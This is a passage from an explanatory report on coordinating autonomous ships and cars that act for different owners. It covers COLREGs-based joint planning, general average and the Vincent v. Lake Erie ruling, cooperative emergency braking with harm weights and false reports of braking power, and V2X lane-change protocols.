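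Lercher and colleagues instead let the ships agree on a joint plan. Each ship ranks avoiding collisions first, then its duties to give way and to stand on, which rank equally, and then its private aims, such as a short route. Private aims can only break ties, so a shipping company can add its own preferences without making an illegal plan acceptable. In one simulated encounter, each of three ships had another on its starboard side. In 102 combinations of routes, no ship had a lawful reason to deviate alone, and the ships' private aims narrowed these to 17.

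The ships can find a combination of routes in two ways without revealing those aims. In *belief play*, each ship assumes only that the others obey the law, works out which combinations would be stable, and broadcasts its list. A combination that appears on every list is stable under everyone's real preferences, and the ships adopt the one that scores best on a public measure of compliance. In the second method, the ships pass a single plan around, and each replaces its own route with the best response to the others until no ship can improve its own route. In the three-ship encounter, belief play took 159 messages and the second method took about 11. The second method can settle on a worse plan, so the ships may have to run it several times.

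No ships collided in the seven encounters tested, which involved up to four ships. Ships failed to meet some duties, but each time the ship could not have done better without increasing the danger of a collision or breaking another duty of equal rank. For instance, when three ships each had another to starboard, all three turned to starboard and so failed in their duty to stand on, which means keeping course and speed.

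The researchers also programmed one ship to head straight for its goal at full speed, and tested whether an auditor could identify it from public information. The auditor did so in three of four cases. In the fourth, the ship was the stand-on vessel relative to both other ships, so its straight course was legal.

This work is not yet ready for use on real ships. The simulated ships committed to complete routes before the encounter began, and the program checked every combination of routes, almost 165,000 in the largest case. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ships. Belief play also assumes that ships list their stable plans honestly. A ship could leave out stable plans it disliked, and the others could not prove it because its preferences are private.

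The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, now has a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) says these ships should comply with the COLREGs, and that avoiding one collision should not create an intolerable risk elsewhere. A human master, who may be in an office ashore, remains responsible at all times. The code also calls for a predefined "fallback state" for when a ship can no longer operate within its limits. Designers will need to choose that state with Rule 17 in mind, because a stand-on vessel that suddenly stops is no longer doing what those navigating the other ship expect.

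The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries don't have to apply it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version, which would come into force in 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. IMO also expects to let ships carry a new radio data system from 2028. It is faster than the current tracking system and can authenticate messages, and ships could use it to exchange proposed routes.

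### Sharing the cost of a sacrifice

The COLREGs don't need to cover costs because a detour is cheap. Throwing cargo overboard is expensive, so merchants developed *general average*, in which "average" is an old word for a loss at sea. The insurance broker Marsh traces it to an ancient Greek maxim that everyone must make good what one person gives up for the benefit of all.

Most of the modern detail is in the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016*. The rules are not a treaty, and CMI (2016), the association of maritime lawyers that maintains them, explains that they apply only when a shipping contract includes them. They cover only extraordinary sacrifices or expenses made intentionally and reasonably, for the common safety, to save the property in a shared voyage from danger.

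Each condition excludes some losses. If a crew floods a hold to put out a fire, the water damage counts because the crew chose it, but the smoke damage doesn't. If a storm has already broken a mast, cutting away the wreckage doesn't count because the mast was already lost. If a crew runs the ship aground to save it, the damage counts even if the storm might have driven the ship ashore anyway.

Suppose a ship worth $6 million carries $3 million of cargo for owner A and $1 million for owner B. In a storm, the master has half of B's cargo thrown overboard, and everything else arrives safely. The loss is $0.5 million out of $10 million, so each owner bears 5%:

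| | Value at stake | Share of the loss | Pays or receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship** | $6 million | $0.30 million | pays $0.30 million |
| **Cargo A** | $3 million | $0.15 million | pays $0.15 million |
| **Cargo B** | $1 million | $0.05 million | receives $0.45 million |

B's share is based on the full $1 million, including the half that was lost. If the lost half didn't count, B would lose only 2.6% of its property while the others lost 5.3%, and merchants would want the master to sacrifice their goods.

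The master can also choose quickly, because the owners have no reason to argue about whose goods to sacrifice. If an owner has property worth *v* on a voyage worth *V* in total, and the sacrifice costs *S*, that owner bears *S* × *v*/*V*. The fraction *v*/*V* is the same whichever goods the master picks, so every owner loses least when *S* is smallest. Throwing away $0.8 million of A's cargo instead would raise B's loss from $0.05 million to $0.08 million, even though all of B's cargo would arrive.

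Fault doesn't delay the sharing either. If one party's mistake caused the danger, the right to contributions stays the same, but the others keep any legal claims and defences they have against that party. Unlike the bargaining solutions, which didn't account for fault at all, general average allows the parties to dispute it later.

### A ship saved at a dock's expense

General average covers property on a shared voyage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) dealt with a sacrifice of property that was not part of the voyage. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth in November 1905 when a storm came up. By the time the ship finished unloading at about ten in the evening, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that broke or wore through. The waves threw the ship against the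 dock all night, causing damage that a jury put at $500.

The court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. If the ropes had broken by accident and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. But the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The court compared this to a starving man who may take food but should pay for it once he can.

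Two judges dissented. They pointed out that the majority's reasoning would have left the ship's owner owing nothing if the original ropes had held all night, even though the damage to the dock would have been the same. They thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners accepts the risk of storms. This is a fair criticism of the majority's distinction, and a dock owner could cover the risk in its fees.

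Still, making the shipowner pay leads to better decisions during the storm. Suppose leaving the dock would cost a shipowner $300 on average, while staying would do $500 of damage to the dock. The shipowner would leave only if they had to pay for that damage.

The dock owner can't use the storm to charge whatever it likes. The court cited *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a dock owner's representative untied a boat that had taken shelter without permission. The boat drifted ashore, and the dock owner was liable. Without that rule, a dock owner could demand almost the value of a ship to let it stay, which would be a pure threat advantage. Under the two rulings, the ship may stay and its owner pays only for the damage it does.

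The shipowner paid the whole $500, whereas B bore part of the loss of its own sacrificed cargo. The difference makes sense because the rest of B's cargo was saved, while the dock was never in danger until the ship used it.

### Acting first and dividing later

Under both legal rules, the people on the spot do whatever makes the total loss smallest, and somebody else divides that loss once there is time. Separating these two decisions can remove most of the conflict between two agents that serve different principals.

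In the unequal version of the bridge case, A has 100 at stake and would lose 40 by yielding, while B has 60 at stake and would lose 10. The robots aren't on a shared voyage, so general average would not apply by law, but their owners could adopt the same formula by contract. A would then bear 100/160 of any sacrifice and B the other 60/160. These are the final results, with A's first:

| | B yields | B holds |
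|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | −31.25, −18.75 | −25, −15 |
| **A holds** | −6.25, −3.75 | −100, −60 |

The game is no longer chicken, because both principals now prefer the same outcome, in which B yields and A refunds 6.25 of the 10. The agents still have to coordinate, since "A yields, B holds" is also an equilibrium, but neither has a reason to insist on it.

The refund is close to the 5 that would split the loss equally and far below the 25 given by the bargaining solutions. It also rewards threats less, because the York–Antwerp Rules value property by its worth at the end of the voyage, not by how badly a wreck would have damaged it. If B fitted a flotation collar, the refund would stay at 6.25 as long as B was in danger, whereas the bargaining payment would rise from 25 to 45.

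This depends on the refund arriving. If each company expects such debts to be paid with probability *q*, then on average B loses 10 − 6.25*q* if it yields and 15*q* if A yields, so B prefers to yield only when *q* is above about 47%. Shipping deals with this risk by collecting money before anyone disputes the shares. Cargo owners may have to put up cash deposits. The *average adjuster*, who calculates each share, must keep these deposits separate from the adjuster's own funds. Robot companies could pay into a fund or carry insurance before deploying their robots.

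Someone also needs the authority to settle disputes. Under the York–Antwerp Rules, the party claiming a loss has to prove it. If an owner supplies no values within 12 months, the adjuster may estimate them, and the owner can challenge the estimate only if it is manifestly wrong. Two robot companies with no contract between them would have neither an adjuster nor an agreed formula, and might have to sue to recover even a small loss, such as the price of some bread.

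The process is still slow. An owner normally has one year to bring a claim after the adjuster issues the calculation, with a final limit of six years from the end of the voyage. Interest compensates for the wait, but a small company may need the cash sooner. The rules let the adjuster leave out cargo whose contribution would not justify the work. Payments between cars for a gap in traffic would need a much cheaper process.

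A harder problem is that the formula only works for losses it includes, and the York–Antwerp Rules exclude losses from delay and pollution, however large. Suppose the ship in the earlier example could have sheltered in a bay instead of throwing B's cargo overboard, and the only cost would have been the $0.2 million A lost by missing its market. Sheltering would have cost less overall, but A would have preferred the jettison, because it would have borne only $0.15 million of that loss and all of the $0.2 million from the delay. The problem is worse for injuries and deaths, which no payment can reverse.

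Finally, paying for losses by value rewards owners who exaggerate. If B claimed its lost cargo was worth $1 million instead of $0.5 million, it would receive about $0.86 million after its own contribution and profit from the storm. The York–Antwerp Rules limit this by taking values from the commercial invoice. They also penalize owners who declare too low a value when the goods are loaded. These owners receive compensation based on the declared value but contribute based on the real one. If B had declared its cargo at half its worth, it would receive only about $0.23 million instead of $0.45 million.

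An invoice issued before the robots set out would serve the same purpose on the bridge, because neither company could change it after a load had gone into the canal. A company could still inflate all its invoices in advance so that other companies' loads were dumped first, but under the sharing formula it would also pay a larger part of every loss.

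## Three cars braking: the middle car decides who is hit

When cars drive close together, a shared emergency can be over in about four seconds, and no later payment can undo an injury. Suppose three automated cars with different owners are travelling in a row, and the front one brakes for a pedestrian. The middle car will hit the car ahead if it brakes too gently, and the car behind will hit it if it brakes too hard. Its software acts for one principal, but how hard it brakes can determine which of the other two cars shares the damage.

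Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023), in *Ethical V2X*, analysed this situation for cars that exchange radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment (V2X). The front car brakes as hard as it can, and so does the rear car after a short delay. The middle car chooses how hard to brake. All the results in this paper and its two successors come from simulations on a straight road.

### A number for harm

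When car 1 collides with car 2, the harm to car 1 is

*H*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) · Δ*v*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and Δ*v* is the closing speed just before impact. Swapping the masses gives the harm to car 2. If a 1-tonne car and a 3-tonne van meet at a closing speed of 4 m/s, the harm is 3 to the car and 1 to the van. The lighter vehicle suffers more because the impact changes its speed more, and crash research links sudden changes in speed to injury.

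The middle car then adds up the harm to all three cars:

*H* = *W*₁*H*₁ + *W*₂*H*₂ + *W*₃*H*₃.

The weights *W* express how important each car is. Setting two of them to zero protects only the remaining car, and setting all three to 1 treats the cars equally. Sidorenko and colleagues leave the ethics of choosing the weights outside the scope of their paper.

Equal weights have the side effect of cancelling out the masses, because the two shares of a collision always add up to the closing speed. A crash in which a small car's share is 3 and a van's is 1 counts the same as one in which two equal cars have a share of 2 each.

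To use the formula, the middle car needs each neighbour's mass, maximum braking, weighting in the sum and vehicle type, which affects how far the cars bounce apart. These hardly change during a journey, so the cars can send them occasionally. Speeds and gaps change all the time, so connected cars have to include them in the status messages they broadcast several times a second. The middle car also has to know when each neighbour will start to brake.

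### When there is room for everyone

In the first example, the front and rear cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². The middle car travels at 18 m/s and can brake at up to 7 m/s². It has a gap of 12 m in front and 10 m behind. It starts braking 0.5 seconds after the front car, and the rear car starts after 0.8 seconds.

The safe range follows from where the cars stop. Measure distances from the middle car's position when the front car starts braking, and ignore the lengths of the cars. The front car stops at 12 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 45.3 m. The rear car starts at −10 m, covers 16 m before it brakes and another 33.3 m while braking, so it stops at 39.3 m. The middle car covers 9 m before braking and 18²/(2*a*) = 162/*a* afterwards, where *a* is its deceleration. It has to stop between 39.3 and 45.3 m:

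39.3 ≤ 9 + 162/*a* ≤ 45.3, so 4.46 ≤ *a* ≤ 5.34.

Any deceleration in that range avoids every crash. Full braking at 7 m/s² causes the rear car to hit the middle car at a closing speed of about 5.7 m/s, or 21 km/h.

Braking as hard as possible therefore isn't a neutral default. Krügel and Uhl (2022) make the same point about ordinary traffic, where every manoeuvre distributes risk between road users and "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the ethical question. In their representative survey in Germany, people's preferences differed significantly from a policy of simply avoiding collisions.

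The safe range is narrow in practice. The rear car travels 2 m every tenth of a second, so braking 0.3 seconds later than expected uses up the 6 m of spare room. A car without a radio could easily be that late. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) assumes that a driver with neither V2X nor driver assistance reacts only after seeing the car directly ahead brake.

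### When somebody has to be hit

The second example shortens the gaps to 5 m in front and 7 m behind. The front car now stops at 38.3 m, but the rear car needs until 42.3 m. It would have to stop 4 m beyond the front car, so no choice by the middle car can prevent a crash. It can only choose among these outcomes:

- *Below 4.14 m/s²*: the middle car hits the front car, and the rear car stops in time.
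- *From 4.14 to 6.62 m/s²*: both collisions happen. Up to 5.01, the middle car hits the front car first. Above that, the rear car hits the middle car first.
- *Above 6.62 m/s²*: the rear car hits the middle car, and the front car escapes.

The paper states that the middle car avoids hitting the front car if it decelerates at "less than 6.62 m/s²". That must be a mistake for "more than", because in the paper a middle car that brakes at 5 or 6 m/s² hits the front car.

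The middle car suffers harm whatever it does. Sidorenko and colleagues do not list the masses for this example, but a follow-up study uses 4.5 tonnes for the front vehicle, 5.5 for the middle one and 5.9 for the rear one. With those masses, and cars that bounce apart at 30% of their closing speed, as the paper assumes, the formula gives:

| Middle car's braking | Harm to front | Harm to middle | Harm to rear | Total |
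|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4.13 m/s²** | 2.50 | 2.04 | 0 | 4.54 |
| **4.5 m/s²** | 2.25 | 2.97 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| **6.63 m/s²** | 0 | 2.45 | 2.28 | 4.73 |
| **7 m/s²** | 0 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 5.19 |

Hitting the front car causes the least total harm, but sparing it adds only about 4%. Minimising total harm therefore rules out the middle of the range but gives little basis for choosing which neighbour to hit. A small error in the estimate of any car's mass, speed or braking could change which choice causes less harm.

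The formula also leaves out the pedestrian. At 4.13 m/s², the impact pushes the front car forward. If the front car keeps braking as before, it stops about 3.9 m further on than it otherwise would, and might hit the person it braked for. The risk to the pedestrian is a much better reason to avoid hitting the front car than a 4% difference in total harm is to hit it. The general framework allows a weight for pedestrians, but the worked examples count only the three vehicles.

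### Agreeing when to brake

The 2023 examples assume that everyone knows when everyone else will brake. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, consider what happens when some radio messages don't arrive. The front car starts braking and repeats a warning at fixed intervals. Each warning may fail to reach one or both of the cars behind.

In what the paper calls normal braking, each car brakes fully as soon as it receives a warning. In cooperative braking, the cars agree before any emergency on when each will start braking, and a car that receives a warning early waits for its scheduled time. The rear car then brakes fully, and the middle car uses the gentler deceleration it has chosen.

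Later starting times make it more likely that everyone has heard the warning, but leave less road to stop in. Suppose the front car sends a warning every tenth of a second and each copy has a 10% chance of getting lost. Waiting for the third copy instead of the first cuts the chance of hearing nothing from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. During the extra 0.2 seconds, a car going 20 m/s travels 4 m, which is the whole shortfall in the second example. For one type of radio, the 2023 paper estimated that delays of about 0.14 seconds for the middle car and 0.16 seconds for the rear car would keep the chance of failure to 1%.

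The plan can still fail if only one car hears the warning in time. If the rear car hears it late, the middle car doesn't know and brakes gently on schedule, while the rear car brakes as soon as it hears. If the middle car hears it late, it brakes fully at once, while the rear car waits until its scheduled time to brake, expecting the middle car to slow gently. The cars don't confirm receiving the warning, but the two generals problem shows that confirmations could not have guaranteed that the plan would work.

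The researchers therefore judge a plan by its *risk*, the average harm over every combination of arrival times, weighted by probability. Their central rule is that cooperative braking must be no riskier than normal braking. The middle car can check this before adopting a plan because it knows how often messages fail.

In one simulation, the cars scheduled their braking for the moment the first warning could arrive. Normal braking avoided an accident only about 15% of the time. Choosing the best deceleration for the middle car raised that to 94% and cut the risk from 2.66 to 0.18. No car waits longer under this schedule than in normal braking, so the two schemes are identical if the middle car brakes fully, and the whole improvement came from the middle car braking more gently.

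Another simulation shows why the chance of escaping unhurt is a poor target when a crash is hard to avoid. Normal braking avoided a crash in 1.8% of cases, and cooperative braking never did. But cooperative braking kept the total harm to 2 or less in 88.7% of cases, compared with 1.8% for normal braking. Most passengers would presumably give up a 1.8% chance of avoiding a crash to make a serious one so much less likely.

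The protocol seems stricter than necessary in setting an exact braking time for the rear car. When a crash is avoidable, braking earlier can only leave the middle car more room, so the agreed time could be a deadline instead. Waiting would help only a fourth car behind the rear car, which the model leaves out.

### Letting the middle car learn

A constant deceleration is easy to calculate but may not be the best way to brake. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained a program that can vary the middle car's braking from moment to moment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in simulation and gets higher scores for better results.

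They also built a hybrid as a safeguard. When an emergency starts, the car predicts the harm from the learned braking and from the best constant deceleration, then uses the option with less predicted harm. They ran the hybrid on 10,000 random scenarios with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. SAC and PPO are two standard learning algorithms.

| | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
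| **Full braking** | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| **Best constant deceleration** | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| **Hybrid trained with SAC** | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| **Hybrid trained with PPO** | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The earlier method mostly makes crashes milder, and collisions remain common. The average harm per run with a collision falls from about 36 to 12. The hybrids prevent many of those collisions and make the remaining ones slightly milder. The 59% collision rate is high partly because the gaps between cars were less than 0.6 seconds of driving. Judging by the stopping distances, in more than half of these scenarios the rear car could not have stopped in the road the front car left, however the middle car braked.

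These harm figures aren't comparable with the earlier 2.66 and 0.18, because the 2025 study squares the closing speed. Squaring makes the measure proportional to the energy of the crash, and it can change which braking level is better. In the second example, braking at 4.5 m/s² causes two collisions, with closing speeds of 4.1 and 2.2 m/s, while full braking causes one at 5.2 m/s. Full braking is better on the original measure, with a total of 5.2 against 6.3, but worse on the squared measure, at 27 against 21.5. A designer who squares the speed therefore accepts more people in minor crashes to avoid a harder one.

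The safeguard matters most when training has gone badly. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used a PPO program whose training they had stopped early. Alone, it caused an average harm of 12.2, compared with 9.9 for the best constant deceleration. The hybrid reduced the average to 7.4 by rejecting the learned braking whenever it predicted more harm. But both predictions use the same data about the other cars, so comparing them can't detect a false report.

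In one scenario, the programs made opposite choices despite being trained with the same scoring rule. The one trained with PPO sped up before braking hard and kept further from the rear car. The one trained with SAC slowed down almost throughout and kept further from the front car. Their average scores were almost the same, so an owner comparing only those scores would not see that the choice of training algorithm affected which neighbour had more protection.

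### Would the middle car keep to the plan?

None of these papers treats the cars as rivals. In the first example, the cars have no reason to compete, because a middle car that abandons the plan and brakes fully gets hit from behind. Even an owner who didn't care about the other cars would want the middle car to use the safe range. Much of the benefit that the papers describe as ethical comes simply from better information.

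Even when a crash is unavoidable, the middle car's interests are close to the group's. It is in every collision, so if all three cars have the same mass, it suffers exactly half of the total harm, and minimising the total also minimises its own harm. But if the masses differ and the closing speeds are similar, it does better to hit the lighter neighbour. For example, a van between a small car and a lorry would suffer less harm by hitting the small car.

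Braking to reduce harm may cost the middle car's owner more in repairs. Insurers usually blame the driver behind in a rear-end crash. In the second example, if the middle car brakes at 4.13 m/s², its owner would probably have to pay for the damage to the front car. If it brakes at 6.63 m/s², it suffers about 20% more harm, but the rear car's owner would probably pay. A company that programmed its cars to limit its own costs might therefore have them brake hard enough to be hit from behind. It could also choose full braking, which looks blameless but makes the crash worse for both cars.

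The sharper conflict is between the owners of the front and rear cars, who have opposite interests and no control over the choice. The rule that cooperation must not raise the risk gives them little protection because it applies to the total risk. In the second example, full braking causes a total harm of 5.19, none of it to the front car. Braking at 4.13 m/s² instead cuts the total to 4.54, so the rule allows it, but the harm to the front car rises to 2.50, which leaves its owner worse off than if the cars had not cooperated.

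In bargaining terms, full braking is the fallback outcome, and an agreement has to leave every party at least as well off as full braking would. Braking at 6.63 m/s² meets this condition, because the middle and rear cars both do better and the front car remains unharmed. A protocol could enforce the condition by applying the risk limit to each car separately. In this case, that raises the total from 4.54 to 4.73, which seems justified to keep owners from switching the system off.

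Owners might accept the looser rule if their cars were equally likely to be in any position, since each owner would then gain from the lower total over time. That condition is plausible for taxis in a city, but less so for lorries that travel in a fixed order.

The middle car may also control whether the rear car receives the warning. In a simulation in *LAST-V2X* (2026), the front car was out of the rear car's radio range and hidden behind the middle one. The rear car got the warning in time only if the middle car relayed it, which gave the rear car 2 more seconds of notice. The middle car's owner has good reason to want the warning relayed, since the middle car is the one that gets hit if the rear car brakes too late.

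*Towards Emergency Braking as a Fail Safe State in Platooning* proposes instead that the leader of a closely spaced group announce that it will brake, wait briefly, and then brake at the same moment as the others. In the second example, a shared start after 0.2 seconds would leave room for all three cars, but the front car would travel 4 m further towards the pedestrian before slowing. The paper argues that coordination permits harder braking, which can make up the distance. If the front car already brakes as hard as it can, the delay protects the cars behind but increases the danger to whoever is in the road.

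### Who sets the weights

Small changes in the weights can decide who gets hit. With equal weights in the second example, the middle car hits the front one. If the front car's weight rises from 1 to 1.1, the weighted total for braking at 4.13 m/s² rises to 4.79, above the 4.73 for braking at 6.63 m/s². The middle car then brakes harder, and the rear car's passengers suffer the crash instead because their weight is about a tenth lower than the front car's.

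If owners set the weights for their own cars, they would all choose the highest weight allowed. Charging for higher weights would discourage this but would also let rich owners pay to move crashes onto other people.

The number of passengers is a more appealing basis for deciding who is hit. In Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars* (2024), Sidorenko describes three cars that carry different numbers of people and cooperate to "save the most people". Evans (2025) summarises the public sector's position as forbidding decisions that use certain personal characteristics, such as gender, or that trade some people off against others. Counting passengers uses no personal characteristics, but it could conflict with this position because it trades people off.

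National law may not settle the matter. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving. Weighting every vehicle equally is probably the easiest starting point to defend, because it requires no information about who is inside. But it treats a full minibus like an empty delivery van. Whether a car may accept harm to its own passengers to protect others is a separate question.

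### False reports

The effect of a car lying about its mass depends on how much the middle car counts harm to each car. If it counts them equally, the masses cancel out of the total for any single crash, so a lie only affects the prediction of how the cars move after the first impact. If harm to the front car counts twice as much as harm to the middle car, the front car gains by claiming to be lighter. Suppose both have a mass of 2 tonnes and would collide at 4 m/s. The true weighted harm is 6, but if the front car claims to be 1 tonne, the middle car calculates 6.7 and has more reason to let the rear car hit it instead. If the middle car cares only about its own passengers, a neighbour gains by claiming to be heavier, because that makes a collision with it look worse.

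Lies about braking power are more useful. In the first example, if the middle car brakes at 4.9 m/s², the centre of the safe range, it stops 3.3 m behind the front car and 2.7 m ahead of the rear one. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² but claims it can manage only 5.5, the safe range appears to end at 4.86. The middle car then brakes at 4.66 and stops 1.6 m behind the front car and 4.4 m ahead of the rear one. The lie gives the rear car 1.7 m more safety margin and takes the same distance from the gap between the other two.

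The front car gains by lying in the other direction. If it claims to brake at 6.5 m/s², it appears to stop sooner, so the middle car brakes harder and leaves it more room. If both neighbours lie in these ways, the apparent safe range shrinks to 4.80–4.86. If the lies were slightly bigger, the middle car would see no safe range and would start planning for an avoidable crash.

An honest mistake can be worse than these lies. Suppose the rear car reports that it can brake at 7 m/s² because its software doesn't know the road is wet, when it can manage only 6 m/s². The middle car aims for the centre of a range that now seems to reach 6.3 m/s², so it brakes at 5.4 m/s², and the rear car hits it at about 2 m/s. Braking power depends on load, tyres and weather, so a company accused of lying could often blame the conditions.

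Penalties for misreporting are possible in principle. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) simulated cars at a junction that report how much their time is worth. The cars always gained by exaggerating when there were no payments, but lying tended to leave them worse off when they paid for priority. A similar charge is harder to design for braking power, because the rare emergencies in which a lie benefits a car may also injure the people who would have to be compensated.

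A more direct defence is to limit how much any report can change what a car does. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites a highway study in which corrupting even a limited share of the messages between vehicles could lead to collisions. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) describes a filter that limits how strongly a car responds to the acceleration reported by the car ahead. The car also brakes hard if it gets too close to stop safely.

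The middle car could have a similar limit. Its radar measures the gap to the car in front and that car's speed, so it can rule out braking too gently to avoid hitting that car, whatever the rear car reports about its brakes. Its sensors cannot measure the rear car's braking power before that car brakes, so it still has to trust the report or allow for a range of values. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) also uses communicated braking abilities, but its protocol keeps the vehicles safe when communication fails. The simplest protection is a longer gap. In the second example, an extra 4 m between the cars would have been just enough for all three to stop without a collision.

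## Cars that ask one another to give way

The three cars in the braking protocol could only choose how hard to brake. With a second lane, a neighbouring car might prevent the crash by slowing down or moving over, but the car that needs room has to alert it first. Engineers have designed messages for such requests, mostly for ordinary lane changes, where a refusal delays the car by a few seconds.

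### Asking for a gap

In the United States, the main protocol is J3186, which appeared in March 2023 as SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). SAE is an engineering association that writes standards for vehicles. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, describe a complete version for motorway lane changes, based on SAE's guidelines. Suppose car A wants to move into the next lane, just ahead of car B. The cars use these messages:

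- *Intent*: every car broadcasts its plans for the next few seconds, at least once a second.
- *Request*: A asks B for room, and repeats the request every tenth of a second for up to one second.
- *Response*: B offers to make room.
- *Confirmation*: A accepts the offer, and the manoeuvre begins.
- *Execution status*: B reports that it is carrying out its part.
- *Cancellation*: A calls the manoeuvre off.

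B then brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and holds its new speed. A changes lanes only when the gap is large enough. Five seconds after it starts braking, B is 9 m behind where it would have been, about a quarter of a second's driving at 120 km/h.

Lost messages do little harm. If B never receives the confirmation, it stops waiting after a second and does not brake. A detects no gap and stays in its lane. The two generals problem can therefore make A miss a chance to change lanes, but it can't cause a crash, because A relies on a gap it can measure instead of on B's promise.

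European engineers have favoured a different approach. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) calls the American protocol explicit and the planned European one implicit. In an implicit protocol, car A broadcasts both the path it plans to follow and the path it would prefer. If car B changes its plan to leave the preferred path clear, A infers that B is making room. This suits situations that change quickly, since the cars don't have to renegotiate after each change. An explicit agreement leaves a clearer record of what each car agreed to, which matters if somebody later claims compensation.

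### When a car refuses

In the lane-change protocol, B refuses by carrying on as before, and gives no reason. It must send its next message within a tenth of a second, and an ordinary intent message counts as a refusal. This lets A distinguish a refusal from a lost message, which ESA could not do when SpaceX failed to answer its email.

These protocols don't oblige B to help. According to Häfner and colleagues, most leave the final decision to each vehicle. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2021) also disclaims any suggestion that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Not depending on cooperation is a sensible starting point, since most cars on the road can't receive a request.

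*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out when a car may refuse to give way. At any moment, each disputed area of road has one owner. Other cars must stay out unless the owner lets them in, and a car that enters without permission is responsible for any crash. The owner may give up a *negotiable area*, which affects only interests such as its speed, but not a *forbidden area*, which it needs for safety. The paper rejects a general duty to yield to every lane change, partly because other cars could then block the same car repeatedly.

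That reasoning is much weaker in an emergency. Suppose A cannot stop before a stationary lorry, and B could let it in safely by falling back 9 m. If B refused, it would save a quarter of a second, but A would have a serious crash. A protocol could require B to accept when its own loss is below a small limit and the other car faces a collision. Ships already have a similar duty under Rule 17, which eventually requires the stand-on vessel to act. To stop drivers in a hurry from declaring false emergencies, an auditor could check A's sensor record for the lorry.

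### Calling it off

Traffic can change after two cars have agreed. In their June 2026 study, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested a simple rule under which A cancels the agreement as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes. B then stops slowing down and must send a new message within a tenth of a second to inform A that it is free.

They simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction and 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. A fifth of the vehicles were lorries. For each setting, they ran 20 simulations of 200 seconds, with and without cancellation.

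Cancellation halved the average time cars spent on each failed attempt. In medium and heavy traffic, cars started 20–30% more attempts, and at densities of 20 to 35 vehicles per kilometre per lane, 5–7% more succeeded. Uncancelled failures fell to about a third, but cancelled attempts alone outnumbered all the failures in the simulations without cancellation. Total failures therefore rose by more than a third, and the total time wasted on them fell by less than a third. The simulated cars also predicted nearby traffic unusually well, so real ones might start even more attempts that fail.

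Only A can send a cancellation. This is mostly right, though it seems unfair to B, which has to give way. A can give up the gap at any time without endangering anyone. If B closed the gap as A moved into it, the two could crash. A better rule might also let B cancel until A starts to cross the line, for example if a lorry comes up fast behind B.

### Swerving to make room

The British project MuCCA (Multi-Car Collision Avoidance), led by the engineering company Applus+ IDIADA, tried to use cooperation to prevent crashes. The company's *MuCCA* describes a £4.6 million project, due to end in March 2020, to develop a driver aid for avoiding motorway pile-ups.

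For the project, Wartnaby and Bellan simulated a method in which each car repeatedly calculates and broadcasts two paths (*Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control*, 2019). Its *planned path* is the safest it can find, given the other cars' plans. Its *desired path* is the one it would take if the cooperating cars made way. Each car strongly avoids the others' planned paths and weakly avoids their desired paths.

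In one example, two cars travel side by side at 15 m/s, and a stationary car blocks the first one's lane 22 m ahead. The first car's desired path is to swerve around it, but its neighbour is in the way, so it plans to brake. The neighbour receives the desired path and plans to move over. When the first car receives this new plan, it changes its own from braking to swerving. If a third car leaves the neighbour no room to move, the first car keeps braking.

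The first car could also have stopped in time, since it needed only about 11 m at the simulation's braking limit of 10 m/s². Wartnaby and Bellan chose settings that favoured swerving to see whether cooperation would emerge. Cooperation would matter more at 30 m/s, when a car needs 45 m to stop.

Each car chooses the path with the lowest total cost. The two main terms, for cars A and B, are

*C*(closeness) = *W*₁ · Σ 1/*d*²,

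*C*(collision) = *W*₂ · (|*v*_A − *v*_B|² + *v*²_min/4),

where *d* is the distance between the cars at each predicted moment, *v*_A and *v*_B are their velocities, *v*_min is the speed of the slower one and the *W*s are weights. Other terms discourage sudden steering, lost speed and leaving the road. The penalty for leaving the centre of a lane is small, so a car readily moves over for another.

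The collision term penalises glancing blows less than direct hits. Hitting a stationary car at 15 m/s scores 225, while side-swiping a neighbour moving at 14 m/s in the same direction scores 1 + 49 = 50. In the two-car example, Wartnaby and Bellan had to set the collision weights to zero because the first car might otherwise have chosen to side-swipe its neighbour whether or not it cooperated.

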